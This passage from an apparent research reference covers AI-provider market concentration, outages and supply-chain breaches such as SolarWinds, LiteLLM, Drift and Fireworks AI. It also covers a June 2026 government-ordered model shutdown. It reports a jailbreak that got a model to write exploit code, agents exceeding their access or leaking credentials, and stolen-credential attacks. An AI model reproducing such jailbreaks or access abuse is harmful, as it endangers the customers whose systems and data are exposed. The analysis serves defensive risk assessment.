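Most public figures on business spending for AI models come from investors. Menlo Ventures, a major shareholder in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 US decision-makers for *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. It estimated that Anthropic took 40% of business spending on models that customers build into their own software, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those shares give a concentration index of about 2,800, which is what 3.5 firms of equal size would give, so the model market looks far more concentrated than the cloud market. Menlo has an interest in a ranking that puts Anthropic first, and its figures date from late 2025.

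Synergy's ranking allows a newer but less precise comparison. It put Anthropic at 2% of cloud infrastructure spending and OpenAI at about 1% in the third quarter of 2026. Because Synergy rounds to whole percentages, Anthropic's share could be anywhere from equal to OpenAI's to five times as large.

The public evidence on agent platforms is mostly vendors' own customer counts. According to Advanced Television, one Microsoft platform for building AI software had more than 80,000 customers in late 2025 and offered over 11,000 models. Such counts can't be turned into market shares, because a customer may be an insurer that processes its claims with agents or a developer who tried the product once.

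Investment also links the cloud and model markets. The US Federal Trade Commission used compulsory orders to obtain the terms of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), says the cloud companies received equity or revenue rights and, in some cases, rights of consultation and control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it more expensive for a developer to change clouds and could give the cloud company sensitive information about the developer's business.

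Anthropic has since spread its infrastructure purchases across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and SpaceX, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Having several suppliers makes Anthropic less exposed to pressure from any one of them, but its customers now depend on all of them, usually without knowing which one is running their agent on a given day.

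### Why spending is a poor measure of authority

A provider's market share can differ widely from its authority. Suppose 1,000 firms choose among three providers. Provider A sells a research assistant that mostly reads documents, Provider B sells agents for finance and customer support, and Provider C sells a writing tool. The numbers below are invented.

| Provider | Customers | Permissions per customer to change data or move money | Total such permissions | Share of permissions |
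|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1 | 500 | 11% |
| B | 300 | 12 | 3,600 | 80% |
| C | 200 | 2 | 400 | 9% |

Provider B has 30% of the customers and 80% of the permissions that matter most. The concentration index is 3,800 when calculated from customer shares and about 6,600 when calculated from permission shares. The higher figure is equivalent to a market of 1.5 equal firms. Sales figures can also overstate how concentrated authority is, as they would if the company with the largest sales dealt mainly in read-only research.

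Counting permissions would still be a crude measure, because permission to edit one calendar would count the same as permission to release payments, and an administrator's single approval may cover thousands of employees. A useful count would separate read access from write access and record how long each permission lasts and whether an agent can use it without a person's approval.

No major provider or regulator appears to publish such a count, although several companies could. Google and Microsoft issue the tokens for the accounts they host, so they can see how many tokens each outside application holds and what scopes those tokens have. An agent platform can count the tokens in its own vault.

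The closest official record of this dependence covers contracts. European Union law requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, including which ones support critical functions and how hard each would be to replace. In November 2025, the European supervisory authorities used these registers to name 19 suppliers as critical to the financial system, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The registers can show how many banks use the same supplier, but not how many let that supplier's software send payments for them.

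The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined reliance on a few suppliers of generative AI in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025). It found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and faced the same shortage of comparable data. It suggested indicators such as how critical a service is and how easily a firm could replace it. These would measure dependence well, but a regulator interested in authority would also have to track the permissions routed through each provider.

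### How many suppliers firms use and how often they change

Some of the best survey evidence comes from the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, because regulated firms have reason to answer their supervisors carefully. *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024) covers 118 firms. Outside suppliers provided a third of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three most frequently named suppliers accounted for 73% of mentions of cloud providers, 44% of mentions of model providers and 33% of mentions of data providers. These shares don't reflect spending, so a small trial counts as much as a system that a whole bank runs on.

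The same survey gives a rough idea of how much firms let AI decide. It found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms answered before agents that act on accounts became common in offices, so the 2% figure may be badly out of date.

In 2025, SailPoint, which sells software for managing access, commissioned a survey of 353 technology professionals responsible for security. Of these, 82% said their organizations used AI agents, and 80% said the agents had done something unintended. In 39% of cases an agent had reached a system it wasn't supposed to reach, and in 23% someone had gotten an agent to reveal login credentials. SailPoint profits from concern about such incidents, and the respondents were reporting what they remembered or suspected. The figures are better evidence that security staff don't know the limits of their agents'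 access than of how often agents exceed it.

Many firms use several AI suppliers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% the year before. But firms tend to pick different models for different jobs, which limits the protection they get from having several suppliers. A company that writes code with one supplier's model and answers customers with another's has no backup for either task.

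Few firms change their AI or cloud supplier. In a mid-2025 Menlo Ventures survey of 150 technical leaders, 11% had switched model providers in the previous year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had made no change. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch providers in a year.

Customers may rarely switch providers because they are satisfied or because leaving is difficult. The CMA found that technical differences between clouds and fees for moving data out discouraged customers from leaving. The evidence for models is more mixed. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, which suggests that its early lead was not secure. This fall is compatible with low switching if most of the growth in spending came from new projects, since firms choosing a model for the first time can pick any provider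 but usually stay with their choice two years later.

A better survey question would be how long a firm would need to move a working agent to another provider, including its permissions, instructions and the checks around it. Published surveys seldom include this question. An answer from a firm that had rehearsed the move would be much more useful than a guess.

### Outages as natural experiments

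An outage resembles an experiment because a supplier becomes unavailable for reasons unrelated to any one customer. The table lists recent outages, with those from September 2026 shown in Pacific time.

| Outage | Immediate cause | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | Withdrawn after 78 minutes, with days of repairs | 8.5 million Windows machines |
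| AWS, October 2025 | Conflict between automated processes that left a database service without an address | About 15 hours | Banks, games, messaging and government services in many countries |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file that crashed traffic-handling software | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | Many websites, including X, ChatGPT and Claude |
| OpenAI, July 19, 2026 | Cloud maintenance in one region | About an hour | ChatGPT, Codex and connectors |
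| OpenAI, July 23, 2026 | Failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider | 6 hours 42 minutes | ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's service for developers |
| Grok, September 3, 2026 | Outage at a data center in Memphis | 3 hours 37 minutes | Grok's apps and developer service |
| Claude, September 3, 2026 | "Infrastructure issue" | Just under 3 hours, ending at 9:16 a.m. | Several Claude models |
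| ChatGPT, September 3, 2026 | Routing error | 34 minutes from 7:43 a.m., with more errors later | Some users of ChatGPT and Codex |

CrowdStrike's security software runs at the deepest level of Windows, and its customers let the company update it remotely. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a file that made the program read a 21st item from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. Withdrawing the file didn't help machines that could no longer start, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the failure hit fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. But those machines ran hospitals, banks and airlines, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies directly lost $5.4 billion. Neither CrowdStrike's share of machines nor its share of spending would have shown how much organizations depended on it.

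The harm also varied widely among customers of the same supplier. Delta Air Lines and American Airlines both lost computers to the same file, but Delta canceled about 7,000 flights over five days, while American returned to a nearly normal schedule much sooner. A firm that is better able to restart its own operations is less dependent on its supplier, and market data can't measure that ability.

The AWS outage spread because AWS's own services depend on one another. According to AWS, two automated processes that maintain internet addresses interfered with each other, and one deleted the address of DynamoDB, a database service in northern Virginia. Engineers restored it within three hours, but other AWS services that relied on DynamoDB took until the following afternoon to recover. Perplexity, an AI search company, also went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS. The failure also disrupted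 changes to access permissions for customers in other regions, since AWS handles some of those changes in Virginia. A customer who wanted to revoke an agent's access during the outage might have had to wait.

Cloudflare's outage trapped customers in a similar way. The company stands between websites and their visitors and filters out hostile traffic. A database change doubled the size of a file that its filtering software loads, which pushed the file over a fixed limit and crashed the software. Some customers tried to route their traffic around Cloudflare, but most couldn't log in to its control panel because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had also failed. They still had the contractual right to leave, but no practical way to do so until Cloudflare fixed the fault.

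ChatGPT and Claude both used Cloudflare to screen visitors, so people had trouble reaching either one during the Cloudflare outage. A firm that kept Claude's website as its backup for ChatGPT's would have found that morning that both relied on the same company.

OpenAI's two July outages show that a failure can start in systems far removed from the product it disrupts. On July 19, cloud maintenance in one region made a copy of a database unavailable (OpenAI, 2026). An internal identity service depended on that database, and the loss disrupted ChatGPT's connectors, conversations and files. Engineers redirected traffic to other regions and restored service within the hour.

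The second outage lasted much longer. A maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider, which OpenAI (2026) doesn't name in its summary, disrupted traffic into and out of one region. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but then the provider's automatic defenses against floods of hostile traffic interrupted the network again. ChatGPT's customers had no contract with this provider and probably didn't know it existed.

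### The morning three rivals failed together

On September 3, 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages. Outages are common, as Walker noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026), but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reported that some Gemini users also complained, although Google had not confirmed a widespread problem.

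Of the three companies, SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, gave the most specific explanation. It reported an outage at its Memphis computing center and apologized to its "impacted compute partners", which it didn't name (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic, one of SpaceXAI's largest tenants, agreed in May 2026 to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis. The Information describes the deal as covering 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

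The timing is consistent with one building having taken down two competing AI services, but does not prove it. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, shows that the company was investigating errors at 6:26 a.m. Pacific time and had identified the cause 15 minutes later. Anthropic's list of affected models included Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 but not its smaller models. Some models recovered nearly an hour before others. This pattern might appear if Anthropic had lost part of its computing power and was moving work elsewhere, but many other faults would produce the same pattern.

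Anthropic's updates don't give the cause of the outage. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the company later attributed it to an infrastructure issue. No public information confirmed a common cause, so a shared failure at Memphis is a plausible but unproven explanation for the Claude and Grok outages.

The case for including ChatGPT is weaker. OpenAI attributed the first errors to its own routing, and they began more than an hour after Claude's. According to ITPro, some users on the social network X suggested that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok had overwhelmed ChatGPT. In its notice of errors in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI said that engineers applied a fix and monitored the recovery, but it did not mention a surge in users. If a surge did contribute, this would be a different sort of correlated failure, in which services that share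 no equipment fail together because each serves as a backup for the others.

The rental contract is enough to establish the risk, regardless of what happened that morning. Suppose Claude and Grok are each unavailable 1% of the time, and a firm uses one as the backup for the other. If their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time for just under an hour a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from a data center they share, both will be down at the same time for about 44 hours a year, and paying for a second supplier will give the firm much less protection than it expected.

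Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, but market data barely reflect this link. Synergy lists SpaceX and Anthropic as separate companies with 3% and 2% of the market, and treating them as one would raise the concentration index by only 12 points from about 1,350. Yet Anthropic's rent is $3.75 billion a quarter, while SpaceX's 3% share is worth about $5 billion. If Synergy includes the rent, most of the cloud revenue it attributes to SpaceX comes from supplying computing for a competitor's models.

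### From dependence to control

Outages help estimate how much customers would lose without a provider's service. They also suggest that the provider might be able to stop its customers' work deliberately, but they are poor evidence that it could make customers obey. An outage affects all customers and comes with no demand. To direct a customer, a provider would have to single it out, state what it wanted, and convince the customer that access would end if it refused and return if it complied. The provider would also lose revenue and alarm its other customers. Deliberate shutdowns are better evidence about these other factors.

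Short outages also don't show whether a firm could switch providers. During a six-hour outage, waiting is usually easier than moving to a competitor, so a firm with a good alternative will behave like one that would need three months to rebuild its agents elsewhere. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to observe an outage that lasted weeks, or follow customers after a supplier closed for good.

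Outages also provide almost no evidence about steering, because a provider that changed what its customers' agents do would leave the service running. The closest example is the CrowdStrike failure, in which the company used authority its customers had delegated to change the software on 8.5 million machines in under 80 minutes, without asking anyone to approve that particular change. The change was a mistake, and it was obvious because the machines crashed. CrowdStrike later let customers choose when to receive such updates, so they could first see what an update did to other companies' machines.

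## Breach reports: when one supplier's access opens many customers

An intruder who breaks into a supplier may gain whatever access customers have given that supplier. Incident reports describe two main ways this happens. Some customers install the supplier's code, and an intruder who alters it can do anything on their machines that the code is allowed to do. Others let the supplier hold credentials for their accounts, and an intruder who copies those credentials can use the accounts from anywhere. Both are supply-chain compromises, attacks that reach many organizations through a supplier they all trust.

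The two routes differ most in cleanup. A service can revoke thousands of stolen tokens in minutes, but somebody has to remove altered code, and anything it installed, from every machine it reached.

### SolarWinds: an altered update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organizations use to monitor their networks. Orion needs wide access to the machines it watches, often including administrators' passwords. By September 2019, intruders had entered SolarWinds' network. They planted a program on the system that turns source code into the finished product. Whenever that system built Orion, the program swapped in one altered file, leaving the source code that engineers reviewed unchanged. SolarWinds then signed the result with its digital certificate, so customers' computers accepted it as genuine.

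Customers began receiving the altered updates in March 2020. After installation, the hidden code lay dormant for up to two weeks, then contacted the intruders' server in traffic that resembled Orion's own. The intruders used the data it sent back to identify the organization and decide whether to continue. In most cases they went no further. In the others, they installed more tools, took administrators' credentials and sometimes forged sign-in tokens that let them read email in Microsoft's cloud.

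The campaign came to light in December 2020, when the security company FireEye investigated a theft of its own tools and traced it to Orion. On December 13, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions or power them down. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy took over the internet address that the hidden code contacted and used it to switch the code off, but this did not remove the other tools the intruders had installed.

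SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 of its roughly 33,000 Orion customers had installed an update that attackers had altered. In a joint statement on January 5, 2021, the FBI, CISA, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also put the number at about 18,000, but said a "much smaller number" had suffered further intrusion, including fewer than ten federal agencies. In February, the White House counted nine agencies and about 100 companies. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

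By those figures, the intruders pursued about 0.6% of the organizations they could have entered. The true share may be lower, because the intruders also broke into some victims by other means. SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had used Orion to hack fewer than 100 customers.

The other 17,900 or so customers escaped mostly because the intruders chose not to pursue them. Each further intrusion took skilled people's time and raised the risk of detection, so a spy service had good reason to be selective. The larger figure is therefore a better measure of the access that had accumulated through one company's updates, while the smaller one is a better measure of the damage. An intruder with more staff, better automation or less need for secrecy might have broken into many more customers' systems with the same access.

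### LiteLLM: a few hours on a public index

LiteLLM is a free package that lets a program send requests to many AI models through one interface. A machine that runs it often stores keys for several AI providers. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two altered versions on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, a compromised security scanner that the project ran in its automated builds.

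The altered package searched for passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts, databases, remote logins and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent any it found to the attackers. One version ran whenever Python started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. A bug in that version made one developer's computer run out of memory, which led to its discovery the same day.

The maintainers told users to treat any installation between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC as suspect. Outsiders estimated that the files were available for less time than that. FutureSearch, whose engineer found the problem, counted about 47,000 downloads in 46 minutes.

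Nobody knows how many organizations those downloads represent. One company's automated build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and many of those copies run on temporary machines that hold few secrets. But other software often installs LiteLLM as a component, so some affected firms may not know they ever had it. Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models, said it was one of thousands of companies affected, but no public list confirms that number.

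Orion's altered updates circulated for almost nine months, and LiteLLM's for a few hours at most. But LiteLLM's attackers were collecting credentials, so the harm could continue after the altered package was gone. PyPI could remove the package for everyone, but each stolen key kept working until its owner replaced it.

### Drift: tokens from a chat agent

When an attacker gets in through a supplier's credentials, the customer may have no faulty software to find. Drift, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on companies' websites and records promising ones in the companies' customer databases. Salesforce hosts many of those databases, so Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts.

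Salesloft's investigators found that intruders had been in its account at GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. From there they reached Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Between August 8 and at least August 18, the intruders used the tokens to export records from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat analysts reported that the intruders then searched the records for other credentials, such as passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

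Google's analysts estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. On August 28, they warned that the problem extended beyond Salesforce. On August 9, the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google revoked those tokens too, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially stolen.

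The consequences differed among customers. The thieves took customer data from Cloudflare, the web-traffic company, including support records that contained 104 of Cloudflare's own access tokens. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and saw no sign that anybody had used them, and no further break-in is known. Okta, the identity service, lost nothing. It reported that the thieves tried a token for its Salesforce account but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses.

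The chokepoint effect worked in the customers' favor here. Because every token passed through Salesforce's servers, Salesforce could cut off Drift's access to all its customers in one step, without waiting for 700 security teams to act. But this step only covered credentials that Salesforce had issued. Each customer still had to search its own records for passwords that employees or clients had pasted there, and replace them one at a time.

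### Context.ai and Vercel: one employee's consent

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, never signed a contract with Context.ai, a small developer of AI office tools. But at least one Vercel employee had signed up for a Context.ai product with a work Google account and allowed all the permissions it requested.

Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud environment in March 2026 and blocked the access. It later concluded that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens. The intruder used one of these tokens to take over a Vercel employee's Google account, moved from there into some of Vercel's internal systems, and read environment variables belonging to some customers. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and they often include passwords and keys. Vercel stored variables that customers had marked as "sensitive"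 in a form that nobody could read back, and it found no evidence that the intruder had obtained any of those.

Vercel's April 19 bulletin described the affected customers as a limited subset. Vercel contacted those customers directly, but firms that had heard nothing also had to decide what to do. AI Stats' *Security Notice* (2026) says that the small service replaced its internal keys and advised all its customers to replace theirs. By April 21, it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data. AI Stats took these steps because an employee of Vercel, its hosting company, had once clicked through a consent screen for a product that AI Stats had no reason to know about.

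The case is good evidence that attackers can use a small supplier to get into a much larger one. It is weaker evidence about accumulation, because the known damage at Vercel came through one account, and Context.ai would have been a risk to Vercel even with no other users. The risk that did depend on scale came from Vercel, where many companies kept their keys.

Other companies hold similar collections. In May 2026, Braintrust, whose tools help companies test AI applications, asked its customers to replace their stored keys after an intruder entered one of its cloud accounts. WorkOS supplies sign-in services to other software companies, so a thief who stole its secrets might be able to sign in as those companies' users.

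### Fireworks AI: one provider and three customers

The October 2026 breaches at Fireworks AI come closest to the situation this reference describes. Fireworks runs openly available AI models for more than 10,000 customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July.

On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had reached the settings for customers' model evaluation jobs, which included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said a limited number of accounts were affected. It had no evidence at that time that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic (the text sent to and from the models).

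A month later, on November 9, investigators Fireworks had hired from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported that the intruder had also taken account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the stolen data included secrets, datasets and the weights of partly trained models. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

Fireworks also disclosed a second incident. On October 23, attackers breached an outside cloud company that hosted its research machines. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the attackers used that company the next day to reach Fireworks's development machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks hasn't named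 the cloud company or explained how the intruder obtained its internal credentials.

Fireworks responded by revoking credentials, removing excess permissions and isolating affected systems. It also switched off some features for importing and exporting datasets, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November bulletin. The only data known to be stolen was stored data. Fireworks had still found no evidence that the intruders obtained prompts or outputs from its inference service, which doesn't retain them by default.

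#### Uber

Uber kept drivers' information in a cloud environment it had built for Fireworks to use. On October 7, an intruder used Fireworks's valid credentials to read that information. Uber's alerts never went off, as David (2026) notes in *Fireworks AI Breach*, citing the company's public filings. Fireworks told Uber on October 9, and Uber cut its data connections the same day.

Fireworks found the misuse and began containing it on October 6, a day before someone read Uber's data. A warning that day might have prevented the theft, although Fireworks may not yet have known which customers were at risk.

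Uber hasn't published the total number of people affected. The notices that give counts cover 7,870 people: 3,430 in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island. Stan (2026), in *Uber drivers' licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack*, points out that the total is probably higher, because Uber also notified residents of California and Illinois without giving a count. The stolen records included driver's license details. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* reports that Uber had found no misuse of the data and was offering drivers free credit monitoring.

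#### Notion

On the evening of November 2, Fireworks told Notion, which makes software for shared documents and notes, that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion found that the data was artificial test material with no customer information. It disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning anyway, and deleted all its data there on November 4.

On November 6, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data after all, and two days later it confirmed which data. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes the data as transcripts of customers' conversations with Notion AI, which Notion had used for a feature that helps customers understand their own AI use. Fewer than 1% of workspaces were affected. For the vast majority of those, the transcripts had no label identifying the writer or workspace, and none contained results from the tools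 the AI had used. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords they had entered in the chats.

Notion had also used Fireworks to run some of the AI models in its product. Notion disabled the feature that the transcripts came from and stopped running models through Fireworks. It could leave overnight because its main product didn't depend on Fireworks. Leaving couldn't recover the stolen transcripts, and deleting the originals on November 4 only protected them from a later theft.

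#### Cursor

Cursor makes a program for writing code with AI agents. It had given Fireworks a key to a cloud storage area the two companies shared. The key was read-only, so its holder could copy files but not change them. An intruder obtained the key from Fireworks and copied records of coding sessions by users who hadn't turned on Cursor's privacy mode. Most of the records were from 2025.

Some of those records contained passwords and keys that Cursor had failed to remove. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Cursor victime d'une cyberattaque*, reports that the intruder used these credentials to enter several online services used by Cursor's staff, and found archived source code, customers' emails to the support team, and secrets that users had sent the team. According to Cursor, the breach exposed coding records for fewer than 0.05% of users without privacy mode and credentials for fewer than 0.01% of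 customers.

Another credential, found in Cursor's internal systems, let the intruder change what Cursor distributed. On October 29, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, Cursor's marketplace for add-ons delivered an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension that tried to install a backdoor, a hidden way to log in to the developer's computer from outside. The copy carried the genuine extension's identifier, so a developer who checked the publisher's name would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's own systems and its official releases were unaffected.

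At most 5,000 users received the altered copy. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that errors in the code, and its lack of administrator rights on most machines, would usually have stopped the remote login from working. The code could still leave the attacker's login key and other files behind, and uninstalling the extension didn't remove them. Cursor hasn't published how many computers ran the code successfully, so the number of users harmed is unknown.

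Cursor took the marketplace offline, rebuilt it and had the attacker's server shut down. After tracing the breach to Fireworks, it moved all its AI traffic elsewhere, deactivated the key and ended Fireworks's access to shared datasets (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The public accounts don't include the date the key stopped working.

#### One intrusion or several

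Uber, Notion and Cursor trace their losses to Fireworks, and all three losses came after Fireworks first found the misuse of its credentials. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. The theft from Uber on October 7 fits the first incident at Fireworks, since the second hadn't happened yet. For Notion and Cursor, the public dates fit either incident. Fireworks attributes the first to a criminal group that steals access to AI models and sells it, but hasn't said who carried out the second. Different thieves could have used the same stolen credentials, since criminals often resell them.

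If one intruder took all three companies' data, a single breach of an AI provider spread to several large customers. If two groups got in separately within three weeks, that would support the theoretical argument, based on attackers' incentives, that a provider with thousands of customers attracts repeated attacks.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the supplier held | Organizations exposed | Organizations shown to be harmed | Time to revocation or removal |
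|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Trusted code with wide access to customers' networks | About 18,000 | Nine US agencies and about 100 companies | Almost nine months from the first altered update to the public warning |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Trusted code on machines that store AI and cloud keys | Unknown; about 47,000 downloads | No reliable count | Hours for the package; longer for stolen keys |
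| Drift, 2025 | Tokens for Salesforce, email and other accounts | More than 700, potentially | Many companies confirmed data theft; no official total | 12 days after first use for Salesforce tokens; up to 19 for email |
| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Tokens for users' Google accounts | Unknown | Vercel and a limited subset of its customers | No exact figure; intrusion found in March, Vercel's bulletin on April 19 |
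| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Customers' keys, datasets and stored records | A limited number of more than 10,000 customers | Three named: Uber, Notion and Cursor | Two days for Uber; overnight after the first warning for Notion; unknown for Cursor |

Where both figures are available, far fewer customers were harmed than exposed. In the probability example, a breach at the invented provider exposed all 1,000 customers at once, but real intruders seem to reach or choose only some of them. At Fireworks, even a hundred affected companies would be less than 1% of its customers. The example still describes SolarWinds reasonably well, since everyone who installed the altered updates was exposed, but it overstates how many suffered a further intrusion.

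An intruder may get in through either code or credentials, but the attack often goes on to involve both. At SolarWinds, altered code let the intruders forge sign-in tokens. In the LiteLLM case, attackers obtained a publishing credential through a compromised scanner and used it to release code that collected more credentials. The Cursor intruder began with a key that could only read files and ended up distributing software to thousands of developers.

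That last case shows why a simple count of permissions can mislead. The key could only read old records, but the authority it gave depended on what those records contained. A security team would normally rate such a key as low risk, and an inventory of who can change data or move money would omit it. The thieves who used Drift's tokens likewise searched support records for passwords. Stored conversations with AI agents are likely to contain especially many, since people give agents passwords to get work done and the agents' tools may print others.

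Early reports also understated the breach in several of these cases. Google initially described the Drift thefts as limited to Salesforce. Fireworks had no evidence in early October that customers' datasets were affected, but later found that some were. Notion was first told that only test data was involved, and Cursor knew of one altered version of the extension before it found a second. Investigators learn more as they work, so these revisions need not imply concealment. But a customer who waits for a supplier to confirm a loss will usually act too late. Notion did better by disconnecting when it had reason to think it had lost nothing of value.

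Tokens that expire within minutes would have helped in some of these cases, if the thief couldn't renew them. They would not have protected the passwords that people had typed into support tickets and chats.

### What breach reports can't measure

Incidents become public when someone detects them and then chooses, or is required, to disclose them. American state laws require companies to notify people when they lose certain personal information, such as driver's license numbers. That is why there are exact counts of the Uber drivers affected in three states, but not of the companies whose keys Fireworks lost. A count based on breach notices will be more complete for personal records than for authority over accounts.

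Five memorable cases can't show how often AI providers expose their customers. To estimate that, a researcher would also need to know how many providers went a year without a breach, how many break-ins reached nobody's data, and how many intrusions no one has found. The cases also can't show whether customers would have been safer on their own, because small firms that lose their own passwords seldom make the news.

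"Potentially affected" is also a broad term. For Drift, it meant that an organization had connected an account that the thieves could have entered. It covers both companies whose customer records the thieves copied and companies like Okta, whose defenses kept them out. A supplier's percentages can be just as hard to interpret. Notion gave a figure of "fewer than 1%" of workspaces but no count, and one workspace may belong to a student or to a corporation.

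Large suppliers can be breached too, although several of the suppliers here were fairly small and Google or Microsoft might guard tokens much better than Context.ai did. In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge tokens and read email at 22 organizations, including the US State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, found that the key could have opened almost any account on Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key, and the State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. As with SolarWinds, the intruders had access to a vast number of organizations and pursued a few.

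The reports also provide little evidence about lasting control, since the thieves mostly wanted things they could copy or sell. Fireworks blamed its first incident on "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account and sell the access to others. Greig reports that Google and its investigation company Mandiant saw fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in a day, and reach $1 million at some organizations before anyone revoked the access. Some groups now specialize in breaking in and pass the access to others who resell it. That trade makes a provider with many stored keys worth attacking, but nobody involved needs to run a customer's business or influence its decisions.

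This kind of thief is also fairly easy to catch, because the victim receives the bill. Someone who wanted to keep control of an agent platform would use its access sparingly and avoid disrupting customers' work. The SolarWinds intruders wanted intelligence and ran up no charges. They stayed hidden for months inside some very well-defended organizations, and were discovered only after they stole from a security company that investigates breaches.

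## Cases of withdrawn access: who can switch an AI model off

Customers notice at once when they lose access, so withdrawals are easier to document than thefts. Since 2025, governments and companies have cut organizations off from AI models and cloud services. The largest case came in June 2026, when a letter from the US government led Anthropic to disable its two newest models for everyone.

### The Fable and Mythos shutdown

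On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small number of approved organizations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those who work for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

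Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. The letter covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening, including Americans.

The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

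*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an unnamed official who gave Axios a different reason: Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. If that was the real reason, repairing Fable's safeguards would not have been enough to restore access.

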